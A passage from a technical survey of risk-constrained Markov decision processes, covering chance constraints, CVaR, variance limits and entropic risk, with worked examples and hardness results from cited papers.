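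The agent's best action now depends on its total reward so far. In Xu and Mannor's example, the first step adds 1 or −1 with equal probability. At the second step, the agent can accept 0 or gamble on +1 or −2 with equal probability. It succeeds if the final total is at least 0. Always accepting and always gambling both succeed half the time. An agent that accepts after a gain and gambles after a loss succeeds 75 per cent of the time.

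That policy also lowers the expected total to −0.25, compared with 0 for always accepting, and a quarter of its runs end at −3. An agent that is about to miss its target will take a bad bet, since a large failure counts no more than a small one. The same applies to a budget for harm, where exceeding it by 1,000 counts no more than exceeding it by 1. A limit on Conditional Value-at-Risk is a stricter substitute that takes the size of the excess into account.

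As in an ordinary MDP, randomising does not help an agent whose only aim is to maximise the probability of success. The agent needs to remember only its accumulated total.

### The knapsack problem again

Xu and Mannor use a knapsack argument to prove that the problem is NP-hard. The argument is like the one for anytime constraints, but it represents the weights as probabilities. In the drone example, the drone has 10 units of charge and three jobs, which use 6, 5 and 5 units and earn 9, 7 and 7. In the corresponding MDP, the agent can skip or do each job in turn. If it does a job that uses $w$ units, it earns the reward but continues safely only with probability $2^{-w}$. With the remaining probability, it suffers a loss so large that it cannot reach the target.

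The probabilities of surviving each job multiply, so the weights in the exponents add. An agent that does the last two jobs earns 14 and survives with probability $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024. If it does the first job and one other, it earns 16 but survives with probability only $2^{-11}$. Some policy reaches a target of 14 with probability at least $2^{-10}$ exactly when some set of jobs earns 14 and uses at most 10 units of charge. An algorithm that can decide whether such a policy exists would therefore solve the knapsack problem.

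The proof depends on how the MDP's probabilities are written. A weight of one million in a knapsack problem takes only 20 binary digits, but writing $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ as an ordinary fraction takes about a million digits. The translation is short enough only if the MDP can store the exponent instead. The conclusion holds without this assumption, because *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) proves stronger hardness results with probabilities written as ordinary fractions.

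### Carrying the total in the state

If rewards are whole numbers, Xu and Mannor add the accumulated reward $C$ to the state, as in the exact method for anytime constraints. In the new MDP, the reward is 0 until the last step, when it is 1 if $C \ge V$ and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected reward is then its probability of reaching the target $V$, so solving backwards from the final step gives an optimal policy.

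With $T$ steps and whole-number rewards between $-K$ and $K$, the total lies between $-TK$ and $TK$, and each state needs one copy for each possible total. For 100 steps and rewards between -10 and 10 dollars, that is 2,001 copies. Recording the same rewards in cents adds only two digits to each number but raises the count to 200,001, so the algorithm is pseudo-polynomial.

Rewards that are not whole numbers have to be rounded down to multiples of $\varepsilon/T$. The resulting policy can be computed in time polynomial in $K$ and $1/\varepsilon$, and it is at least as likely to reach the target $V$ as any policy is to reach $V+\varepsilon$. This guarantee can be weak if many runs reach $V$ but not $V+\varepsilon$.

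The designer may instead want the highest expected reward among policies that reach the target with probability at least $\alpha$. Xu and Mannor give the enlarged MDP two signals at the last step, the total $C$ and an indicator of whether $C \ge V$. Maximising the expected total while keeping the expected value of the indicator at $\alpha$ or more is a CMDP, which linear programming solves. The optimal policy may now have to randomise, as in any CMDP. Even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard, since this means deciding whether any policy can reach the target with probability at least $\alpha$.

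### Why some results are polynomial and others are not

Haase and Kiefer study the total cost up to a target state that the agent reaches with probability 1 under every policy. Costs are non-negative whole numbers written in binary. Deterministic policies based on the current state and the accumulated cost are sufficient, and the agent can stop counting once the cost exceeds the largest budget. Adding the accumulated cost to the state therefore gives a pseudo-polynomial algorithm here too.

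When costs are written in binary, the problem is hard even if the agent has no choices to make. Suppose each of three steps adds a fixed cost with probability 1/2, and the costs are 6, 5 and 5. Five of the eight equally likely combinations total at most 10, so the run stays within a budget of 10 with probability 5/8. With 50 different costs, there are more than $10^{15}$ combinations, and finding the probability means counting those that fit the budget. Haase and Kiefer prove that deciding whether such a probability reaches a given threshold is complete for PP, a class that contains all of NP. Checking a given policy against a cumulative chance constraint can therefore be intractable, whereas finding its expected cost only requires solving a system of linear equations.

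When the agent can choose its actions, the problem is PSPACE-complete if no state can recur before the target. If states can recur, runs can be exponentially long, and the problem is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. It therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP. The EXP-completeness result covers requirements that combine several inequalities, such as a total between two bounds. For a single budget, Randour and colleagues derive PSPACE-hardness from Haase and Kiefer's work.

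Randour and colleagues also allow several limits, each with its own probability. A delivery company might want its vans to arrive within one hour on at least half of all trips, within two hours on at least 95 per cent, and to stay below a fuel limit on at least half. Each limit applies separately, so the trips that meet the fuel limit need not be the ones that arrive early. Limits on different quantities can force the agent to randomise. If one route always meets the time limit but never the fuel limit, the other does the reverse, and the company requires each limit to be met on at least half of all trips, the agent has to choose between the routes at random with equal probability.

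If weights are non-negative, the algorithm by Randour and colleagues takes time polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the number of requirements. They consider this practical because models are usually large and lists of requirements short. If weights can be both positive and negative and the run has no fixed length, no algorithm can solve every problem with several quantities. Xu and Mannor can allow rewards of both signs because their fixed horizon keeps the totals within a finite range. For discounted totals, nobody knows whether the exact problem is decidable, so Randour and colleagues solve a version that tolerates a small error in the threshold.

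| Requirement | Costs or rewards in the constraint | Sufficient policies | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid unsafe states over a fixed horizon (Schmid and colleagues) | None, only a flag | Mixture of two deterministic policies that see the time and the flag | Polynomial in states, actions and steps |
| Maximise the probability of reaching a target total over a fixed horizon (Xu and Mannor) | Whole numbers of either sign | Deterministic, with the time and the total | NP-hard; polynomial in the size of the rewards |
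| Maximise expected reward with a limit on that probability (Xu and Mannor) | Whole numbers of either sign | Randomised, with the time and the total | NP-hard; polynomial in the size of the rewards |
| Keep the total cost before a target state within bounds, with a given probability (Haase and Kiefer) | Non-negative whole numbers in binary | Deterministic, with the total | PSPACE-complete without loops, EXP-complete with them; polynomial in the size of the budget |
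| Several separate limits on several totals (Randour and colleagues) | Non-negative whole numbers in binary | Randomised, with memory | PSPACE-hard; polynomial in the model, exponential in the requirements |

These hardness results rely on large numbers, and a designer can often choose units that keep the numbers small. For example, a rule might require that the probability of a robot having more than three near misses in a 1,000-step run be at most 0.01. This is a cumulative chance constraint, but the agent only has to distinguish five totals: 0, 1, 2, 3 and "more than three". Adding this total to the state gives an MDP with five times as many states, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time. If costs need finer units, the designer can round them and accept a small overrun, as in McMahan's 2025 algorithm.

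## Measuring the worst runs

A limit on Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), unlike a chance constraint, depends on how far the worst runs exceed the budget. CVaR is harder to optimise than an expected cost, and for several years researchers relied on a planning method that does not always find the policy with the best CVaR.

### A quantile and the average beyond it

Value-at-Risk (VaR) at risk level $\alpha$ is the smallest amount that the total cost $C$ exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

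$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{x : \Pr(C > x) \le \alpha\}.$$

A chance constraint is a limit on VaR, since $\Pr(C>d)\le\alpha$ holds exactly when $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$. CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs, which equals the average of VaR over all smaller risk levels:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du.$$

At $\alpha=1$ it is the expected cost, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible cost.

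In the earlier two-route example, with the size of the harm as the cost and $\alpha=0.05$, Route A causes a harm of 1 on 10 per cent of trips, so every trip in its worst 5 per cent has a harm of 1. Route B causes a harm of 20 on 1 per cent of trips, which is too rare to affect VaR. The other 4 per cent of trips in its worst 5 per cent cause no harm, so the average over that 5 per cent is $0.01\times 20/0.05 = 4$.

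| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| VaR at $\alpha=0.05$ | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ | 1 | 4 |

Route B is safer by VaR and route A by CVaR. If the harm on route B were 20,000 instead of 20, its VaR would still be 0, but its CVaR would rise to 4,000. The ranking by VaR also depends on the risk level, because route B's VaR jumps to 20 when $\alpha$ is below 0.01. Route A is safer by CVaR at every risk level.

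Planning algorithms mostly use a formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{s}\left\{ s + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-s,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

Here $s$ is a threshold, and only the cost above it enters the expectation. Raising $s$ by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by $\Pr(C>s)/\alpha$ times that amount. The total therefore falls while $\Pr(C>s)>\alpha$, so setting $s$ to VaR minimises it. For route A, a threshold of 0 gives 2 and a threshold of 1 gives the correct value of 1. For route B, the minimum is at a threshold of 0, which gives $0.2/0.05=4$.

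CVaR also has a dual form, as the highest expected cost that an adversary can produce by reweighting the outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi\, C] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\xi\le\frac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1.$$

The weight $\xi$ multiplies the probability of each outcome, and the second condition keeps the new probabilities summing to 1. At $\alpha=0.05$ the adversary can make an outcome up to 20 times as likely. On route B it raises the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.20, for an expected harm of 4. On route A it raises the probability of harm from 0.10 to 1, for an expected harm of 1.

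### What a limit on CVaR guarantees

If $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$, the probability that a run's cost exceeds $d$ is below $\alpha$. Otherwise every run in the worst fraction $\alpha$ would have a cost above $d$, and their average cost would exceed $d$. For example, if the CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ is at most 4, fewer than one run in twenty has a cost above 4.

When costs are never negative, the limit also restricts larger harms. For any $k>d$, runs that cost at least $k$ contribute at least $k\Pr(C\ge k)/\alpha$ to the average over the worst runs, so

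$$\Pr(C\ge k)\le\frac{\alpha d}{k}.$$

Markov's inequality gives the same bound for an expected cost of $\alpha d$. For $\alpha=0.05$, $d=4$ and $k=20$, the bound is 0.01, the actual probability of harm on route B.

A limit of $\alpha d$ on expected cost gives the same two guarantees but, unlike a CVaR limit of $d$, it rules out some policies whose cost never exceeds $d$. A CVaR limit is stricter than a chance constraint with the same budget. With a budget of 1 and $\alpha=0.05$, route B satisfies the chance constraint because it exceeds the budget on only 1 per cent of trips, but its CVaR is four times the limit.

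Like a limit on expected cost, a CVaR limit does not cap the worst case. At $\alpha=0.05$, a harm of 20,000 with probability 0.00001 has the same CVaR as route B. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.00001 would reveal the difference, but the designer would then need accurate probabilities for extremely rare events.

### A plan that the agent would later reject

Suppose a rover takes 0 or 10 units of damage on landing, with equal probability. It then drives to its base, either by a road that adds 5 units of damage or by a shortcut that adds 16 units with probability 0.25 and none otherwise. The designer wants to minimise CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$, the average damage over the worst half of missions. There are four deterministic policies:

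| After a good landing | After a bad landing | CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Road | 15 |
| Road | Shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut | Road | 15.25 |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | 15.5 |

Under the best policy, the worst half consists of exactly the missions with a bad landing. All the damage on those missions counts, so after a bad landing the rover should minimise its expected damage by taking the shortcut, where it is 4, rather than the road, where it is 5. After a good landing it should take the road, because the shortcut would push some of the missions with good landings into the worst half.

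Suppose the rover lands badly and recalculates to minimise the CVaR of the damage still to come. The road has a CVaR of 5 and the shortcut has a CVaR of $16\times0.25/0.5=8$, so the rover switches to the road. This reversal is called time inconsistency. A rover that recalculates like this takes the road after either landing, and its CVaR measured from the start is 15 instead of 14.

CVaR has no ordinary Bellman equation for the same reason. An agent can compute an expected cost by averaging over what follows each next state and then averaging those results, because an average of averages is the overall average. CVaR can't be combined this way, because the worst half of the worst half is the worst quarter. If the rover always takes the shortcut, the remaining damage has a CVaR of 8 after either landing. Applying CVaR again to the totals of 8 and 18 gives 18, but the true CVaR is 15.5. Some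 designers do want to apply a risk measure afresh at each step. This is called nested risk, and it is a different objective from the *static* CVaR of the whole run.

In *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, Bäuerle and Ott (2011) give an example of another departure from Bellman's principle of optimality. After a lucky first step, the agent can finish at no cost or incur a needless cost of 0.5. At $\alpha=0.5$ both policies are optimal from the start, because the unlucky half of runs cost more in either case. An agent that minimises only CVaR therefore has no reason to avoid harm on a run that is going well, as long as the run stays out of the worst fraction. Adding a small multiple of the expected cost to the objective would break the tie.

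### Adding the cost so far to the state

Bäuerle and Ott, who call CVaR by its other name, Average-Value-at-Risk, found a correct method based on the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The agent minimises over policies and the formula minimises over thresholds. Two minimisations can take place in either order, so

$$\min_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_s\left\{ s + \frac{1}{\alpha}\min_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-s,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

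For a fixed $s$, the inner problem is to minimise an expectation. An ordinary MDP can do this if its state records how much of the threshold remains. For a run of fixed length, the method is as follows:

1. Add the remaining threshold to the state, starting at $s$.
2. After each step, subtract the cost just incurred. With a discount factor, also divide the result by $\gamma$, which converts it to the units of the next step.
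3. Charge nothing during the run. At the end, charge the amount by which the run exceeded its threshold.
4. Work backwards from the last step to find the best action for every state and remaining threshold.
5. Choose the starting threshold with the lowest value of $s$ plus $1/\alpha$ times the expected charge.

If the rover's threshold starts at 10, 10 units remain after a good landing. The road stays within this limit, while the shortcut exceeds it by 6 with probability 0.25, so the rover takes the road. After a bad landing, no units remain, and the expected charge is 5 for the road and 4 for the shortcut, so the rover takes the shortcut. The objective is $10+2\times(0.5\times0+0.5\times4)=14$, as in the table.

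The resulting policy is deterministic and depends on the past only through the remaining threshold. It also removes the time inconsistency in one sense, because the agent's plan remains optimal at every later step if it continues with its remaining threshold instead of returning to the original risk level. Bäuerle and Ott describe this as a time-consistent interpretation of CVaR, in which the risk level changes during the run.

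The best policy changes with the starting threshold, so the objective may not be convex in the threshold. For the rover, the objective equals 15 at every threshold from about 11.3 to 15, so a search that starts at 13 and only moves downhill makes no progress. Trying every threshold on a grid avoids this problem. Rounding the best threshold up to the next grid point increases the objective by at most the grid spacing, since a higher threshold never increases the charge. If costs are undiscounted whole numbers, the designer only has to try the totals that can occur, because VaR is always one of them. Over a fixed horizon, this gives a pseudo-polynomial algorithm, like the exact methods for cumulative chance constraints.

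The same formula handles CVaR as a constraint. For a fixed threshold $s$, the constraint $s+\mathbb{E}[\max(C-s,0)]/\alpha\le d$ limits an expected cost, so the problem is a CMDP on the enlarged state space. The designer can solve one linear program per threshold and keep the best result. With this constraint, the optimal policy may have to randomise.

The technique of adding information to the state is older than CVaR planning. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces it to a 1977 paper that added a "summary space" to the state to maximise expected utility. The information to add depends on the objective. When harm is measured by the highest cost at any point in a run rather than by the total, *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021) adds the highest cost so far. For VaR, *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) adds a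 remaining threshold, which serves the same purpose as the running total in Xu and Mannor's method.

The main drawback is the size of the enlarged problem. Costs that are not whole numbers make the remaining threshold a continuous variable, even in a finite MDP. *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2016) makes the problem finite by rounding the running cost and ending every run after a fixed number of steps, then solves it with occupation measures. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) still tracks the accumulated cost when it treats static risk.

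### Adding the risk level instead

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, tried to avoid the growing range of accumulated costs by adding the risk level to the state. It always lies between 0 and 1, however long the run. Their method starts from the dual form and splits the adversary's reweighting of whole runs into a reweighting of the next state at each step. The value of a state $s$ at risk level $y$ is supposed to satisfy

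$$V(s,y)=\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{\xi}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\,V\big(s',\,y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big],$$

where the weights $\xi(s')$ lie between 0 and $1/y$ and keep the probabilities summing to 1.

The new risk level $y\,\xi(s')$ is the fraction of runs through $s'$ that the adversary counts among the worst. Under the rover's best policy, the worst half of missions are exactly those with a bad landing. The risk level therefore rises from 0.5 to 1 after a bad landing and falls to 0 after a good one. At level 1 the rover minimises its expected damage, and at level 0 it minimises the worst possible damage. This gives the right choices and the right value, 14.

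The method seemed to have large advantages. Chow and colleagues proved that applying the equation repeatedly converges at the same rate as ordinary value iteration, and they tested an approximate version on route planning in a grid with thousands of states. They also claimed that one computation gives the optimal policy for every starting state and risk level. Several later papers built on the method.

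Convergence shows only that the equation has a single solution. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this solution can differ from the lowest achievable CVaR, however finely one divides the risk levels.

### Where the minimum and maximum change places

Their counterexample has a single decision. An agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 2 it pays 90 whatever it does. In state 1 it can pay 100, or gamble on paying 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The objective is CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$. (Hau and colleagues use rewards, which equal 100 minus the costs given here.)

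If the agent accepts a cost of 100 in state 1, the worst half of runs all have a cost of 100, so the CVaR is 100. If it gambles, 20 per cent of all runs have a cost of 150, 50 per cent have a cost of 90 and the rest have no cost. The average cost of the worst half is then $(0.2\times150+0.3\times90)/0.5=114$. Mixing the two actions gives a CVaR in between, so the lowest possible CVaR is 100.

The adversary can change the probability of starting in state 1 from 0.5 to any number $\zeta$ between 0 and 1. The risk level in state 1 then becomes $0.5\times\zeta/0.5=\zeta$. At that level, paying 100 has a CVaR of 100, while the gamble has a CVaR of 150 if $\zeta\le0.4$ and $60/\zeta$ otherwise. Weighting states 1 and 2 by $\zeta$ and $1-\zeta$ gives these totals:

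| Action in state 1 | $\zeta=0.4$ | $\zeta=0.6$ | $\zeta=1$ | Highest over all $\zeta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 100 | 94 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble | 114 | 96 | 60 | 114 |
| Whichever is cheaper at that $\zeta$ | 94 | 96 | 60 | 96 |

The correct calculation finds each action's highest total over all $\zeta$, then picks the action with the lower maximum, which is 100. The method of Chow and colleagues picks the action with the lower total separately for each $\zeta$, then takes the highest of those totals, which is 96. In the reward version, the true optimum is 0 and the method gives 4.

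The method replaces the minimum over policies of the maximum over reweightings with the maximum over reweightings of the minimum over policies. The new value is never larger than the original and can be smaller, because the agent gets to see the reweighting $\zeta$ before it acts. A real agent sees no reweighting, so in state 1 it has to do the same thing for every $\zeta$ that the adversary might consider.

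When the policy is fixed in advance, there is no minimum to exchange. The first two rows of the table split the adversary's choice in the same way, and their maxima of 100 and 114 are correct. Hau and colleagues prove that the decomposition is exact for evaluating a fixed policy that does not react to the risk level, and suggest that this is why earlier work overlooked the error in choosing a policy. They name half a dozen papers whose claims of optimality fail because of this error, and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Methods that add the accumulated cost to the state are unaffected.

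Adding the risk level does work for VaR. Keeping VaR at or below $x$ means letting at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs exceed $x$. The planner can divide this allowance among the next states, giving state $i$ with probability $p_i$ its own risk level $\zeta_i$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\zeta}\ \max_i\ \mathrm{VaR}_{\zeta_i}(C\mid i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i p_i\,\zeta_i\le\alpha.$$

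Dividing the allowance is now a minimisation, like choosing the policy, so the order of the two does not matter. The maximum over states does not change this, because the agent chooses its action in each state separately and lowering the VaR in one state never raises it in another.

### Understating the harm

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, asked what happens when a designer deploys the policy that the faulty method returns. They proved that, for finite problems with deterministic policies, the computed CVaR of costs is never above the policy's true CVaR and can be below it. The method can therefore make a policy look safer than it is.

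In the example, the adversary's best reply is $\zeta=0.6$, where both actions in state 1 have the same value. The method gives a CVaR of 96, but the policy's true CVaR is 100 if it breaks the tie by paying and 114 if it breaks the tie by gambling. A designer with a CVaR limit of 98 would therefore accept the policy, even though it exceeds the limit whichever way it breaks the tie.

Godbout and Durand trace the gap to the policy's dependence on the risk level. Suppose the agent pays 100 in state 1. To calculate the true CVaR of 100, the adversary has to put all the weight on state 1, which raises the risk level there to 1. But at that level the policy gambles instead of paying. So no sequence of risk levels is consistent with both the worst runs and the actions the agent took in them. The computed value is correct exactly when a consistent sequence exists, and one always exists for policies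 that ignore the risk level.

They also showed that a single deterministic policy based on the state and the risk level cannot always be optimal for every starting risk level. In a version of the example with three actions in state 1, the optimal action there is different for starting risk levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. However, under each of the three optimal policies, the agent arrives in state 1 with a risk level of 0.5. The single policy can take only one action in that situation, so it is wrong for at least two of the starting levels. A better algorithm cannot fix this, because the risk level does not contain enough information to determine the optimal action.

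Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. With a known model, the threshold method can handle several levels at once because its inner problem does not involve $\alpha$. The designer needs only one backward pass over all thresholds, then repeats the search for the best starting threshold for each level.

### When runs have no fixed length

*On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (Piribauer and Baier, 2020) studies CVaR for stochastic shortest path problems, in which costs or rewards accumulate until the agent reaches a goal. An earlier paper, *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018), covers long-run averages and problems with a single reward at the end.

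If the amounts are non-negative whole numbers, Piribauer and Baier's algorithm finds the optimal CVaR in pseudo-polynomial time. It uses a *saturation point*, a total beyond which the agent no longer needs to keep track of the amount accumulated. For costs, this works because every further unit counts in full once a run has reached its threshold, so the agent only needs to minimise its expected remaining cost.

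If amounts can be negative, a run's total may pass any given value and later fall below it. Nobody knows whether an algorithm exists for this case. Piribauer and Baier proved that deciding whether the best CVaR exceeds a given number is at least as hard as the Positivity problem, which has been open for decades. The Positivity problem asks whether every term is non-negative in a sequence where each term is a fixed weighted sum of the previous few, as in the Fibonacci numbers.

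The proof builds an MDP in which the agent must choose between two states after accumulating a total $n$, which can be any positive whole number. The difference between the best values from the two states follows the given sequence as $n$ changes, so always choosing the first state is optimal exactly when no term is negative. The value of that policy is easy to compute, so an algorithm that could determine whether any policy does better would solve the Positivity problem. As with cumulative chance constraints, a fixed horizon avoids this difficulty.

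### Limiting the variance

Variance is an older measure of risk, which Markowitz introduced into portfolio choice in 1952. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, studied how to maximise the expected total reward over a fixed horizon while keeping the reward's variance below a limit.

A variance limit can make an agent turn down a reward. In one of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples, the agent can end the run immediately with nothing, or continue and receive 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it continues, it then chooses whether to add 1. If the variance must be zero, the best policy is to continue, then add 1 after receiving 0 and nothing after receiving 1, so that the total is always 1. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may even seek out losses.

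This is a serious defect for safety, because an agent could meet a limit on the variance of harm by causing extra harm on runs that had gone unusually well. An agent cannot lower CVaR this way, because adding harm to some runs cannot lower the average harm over the worst ones.

Variance constraints are also hard to satisfy. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that even deciding whether some policy has zero variance is NP-hard. In their construction, half of the runs end immediately with a total of zero. In the others, the agent passes through a series of states, each with its own number, and either adds that number to the total or subtracts it. The variance is zero only if these runs also total zero, which requires splitting the numbers into two groups with equal sums. The agent can do this with 6, 5, 5 and 4, for example, but not with 6, 5 and 5. Deciding whether a long list of large numbers can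 be split this way is a well-known NP-hard problem.

If the policy depends only on the time and the current state, the problem remains NP-hard even when all the numbers are small. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, like Gan and Mandal's for subprocess constraints, and needs only rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

Pseudo-polynomial algorithms exist if the policy can also see the running total of the reward. Once the state includes that total, $\mathbb{E}[W]$ and $\mathbb{E}[W^2]$ are linear in the occupation measure, where $W$ is the total reward, but the variance $\mathbb{E}[W^2]-\mathbb{E}[W]^2$ is not. Fixing the mean at $m$ turns a variance limit $v$ into the linear constraint $\mathbb{E}[W^2]\le v+m^2$, so the designer can solve a series of linear programs for different values of $m$. Even so, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) says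 that the finite-horizon problem still lacked an efficient solution method.

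## Exponential weighting and risk measured step by step

An agent that minimises the CVaR of its total cost has to keep track of the cost incurred so far, and it may abandon its plan if it recalculates halfway through a run. Entropic risk avoids both problems by averaging the exponential of the total cost, and nested risk does so by applying a measure such as CVaR separately at each step. Both lead to Bellman equations on the original states, but their values are harder to interpret.

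### Exponential weights

The entropic risk of a total cost $C$, with a parameter $\beta>0$, is

$$\rho_\beta(C)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C}\big].$$

The exponential gives large costs disproportionate weight, and the logarithm converts the result back to units of cost, so a guaranteed cost of 7 has an entropic risk of 7. Entropic risk approaches the expected cost as $\beta$ approaches 0 and the worst possible cost as $\beta$ grows.

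For the two routes, with the size of the harm as the cost and $\beta=0.5$,

$$\rho_{0.5}(A)=2\ln(0.9+0.1e^{0.5})\approx 0.126,\qquad \rho_{0.5}(B)=2\ln(0.99+0.01e^{10})\approx 10.8.$$

Route A's entropic risk is close to its expected harm of 0.1, while route B's is 54 times its expected harm of 0.2. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, note that for small $\beta$ the measure is roughly the mean adjusted by $\beta/2$ times the variance. For costs, this term is added. The approximation gives 0.12 for route A, which is about right, but only 1.19 for route B, because a harm of 20 is too large for $\beta=0.5$ to count as small.

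Entropic risk can also distinguish disasters that the earlier measures do not. A harm of 20,000 with probability 0.00001 has the same expected cost as route B and the same CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$, but its entropic risk is about 19,977. Entropic risk is much less sensitive to the probability of a harm than to its size. If that harm had a probability of $10^{-100}$, its entropic risk would still be about 19,539, so one far-fetched entry in the cost function can dominate the plan.

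The choice of $\beta$ depends on the unit of cost. At $\beta=0.1$, a 10 per cent chance of a cost of 10 has an entropic risk of 1.59, which is lower than a certain cost of 2. If the designer records the same costs in a unit one tenth the size and keeps $\beta$ at 0.1, the gamble has an entropic risk of 77 and the certain cost is 20, so the preference reverses. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, give this dependence on units as the reason practitioners rarely use entropic risk.

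### A bound on large harms

Since $C\ge k$ exactly when $e^{\beta C}\ge e^{\beta k}$, applying Markov's inequality to the exponential gives the Chernoff bound

$$\Pr(C\ge k)\le e^{-\beta k}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C}\big]=e^{-\beta\,(k-\rho_\beta(C))}.$$

The bound for route B with $k=20$ and $\beta=0.5$ is $221.25/22{,}026\approx 0.01$, which is almost exactly the true probability of harm. The bound for route A with $k=1$ and the same $\beta$ is 0.65, but the true probability is 0.10. Raising $\beta$ to 5 lowers route A's bound to 0.106, so no single $\beta$ suits every size of harm.

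A limit $\rho_\beta(C)\le d$ therefore makes the probability of a cost of at least $k$ fall exponentially as $k$ rises above $d$. With $\beta=0.5$ and $d=4$, a cost of 20 or more has a probability of at most $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003. A CVaR limit of 4 at $\alpha=0.05$ guarantees only that this probability is at most 0.01, and it requires that costs are never negative, which the exponential bound does not.

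### Why the past drops out

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, first solved MDPs with this kind of objective. They maximised the certain equivalent of the reward, meaning the sure amount that the decision-maker values as highly as the random total. In terms of costs, let $W_t(s)$ be the lowest achievable expectation of $e^{\beta\times\text{remaining cost}}$ from state $s$ at step $t$. An exponential turns sums into products, so over $H$ steps

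$$W_t(s)=\min_a\ e^{\beta c(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{t+1}(s'),\qquad W_H(s)=1.$$

The lowest entropic risk from the start is $\ln W_0(s_0)/\beta$. The equation for $W$ is as easy to solve backwards in time as the ordinary one. The resulting policy is deterministic and depends only on the state and the time. For endless runs, Howard and Matheson used policy iteration to find the stationary policy with the best certain equivalent per step.

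The agent does not need to remember its past costs, because a cost of $x$ so far multiplies the objective by $e^{\beta x}$ whatever the agent does next, which leaves the ranking of its actions unchanged. The rover in the CVaR example did best by taking the road after a good landing and the shortcut after a bad one. With entropic risk, its choice does not depend on the landing. It prefers the road if $\beta$ is above about 0.038 and the shortcut if $\beta$ is lower.

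More generally, entropic risk has the tower property, which means that taking the entropic risk of what follows each next state, and then the entropic risk of those results, gives the entropic risk of the whole. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh cite a theorem that no other *law-invariant* risk measure has this property (a law-invariant measure depends only on the probability distribution of the total). The entropic family includes the expectation and the worst case as its two limits.

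The agent again needs to remember past costs if entropic risk is a constraint and the objective is expected reward. The Lagrangian subtracts $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}]$ from the expected reward. After a cost of $x$, the exponential of the remaining cost has weight $\lambda e^{\beta x}$, so past costs change how the agent should trade reward against further harm. A designer can avoid this by minimising the entropic risk of cost minus reward, but then has to decide how much reward offsets a unit of harm.

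### Discounting makes the agent bolder over time

Discounting complicates the equation because entropic risk does not scale in proportion to cost. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh use the identity

$$\rho_\beta(\gamma C)=\gamma\,\rho_{\beta\gamma}(C),$$

which moves the discount factor outside at the price of a smaller parameter. At step $t$ the parameter is $\beta\gamma^t$, and the Bellman equation becomes

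$$V_t(s)=\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\rho_{\beta\gamma^t}\big(\gamma V_{t+1}(s')\big)\Big],$$

where the risk measure applies to the random next state $s'$.

Suppose an agent chooses at every step between a certain cost of 2 and a 10 per cent chance of a cost of 10, with $\beta=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9. It takes the certain cost for the first 18 steps and the gamble at every step after that. By then discounting has shrunk the possible cost of 10 to about 1.5, and the exponential penalises that risk too little to outweigh the gamble's lower expected cost. The harm is just as bad for whoever suffers it later, so a designer who wants constant caution should not combine entropic risk with discounting.

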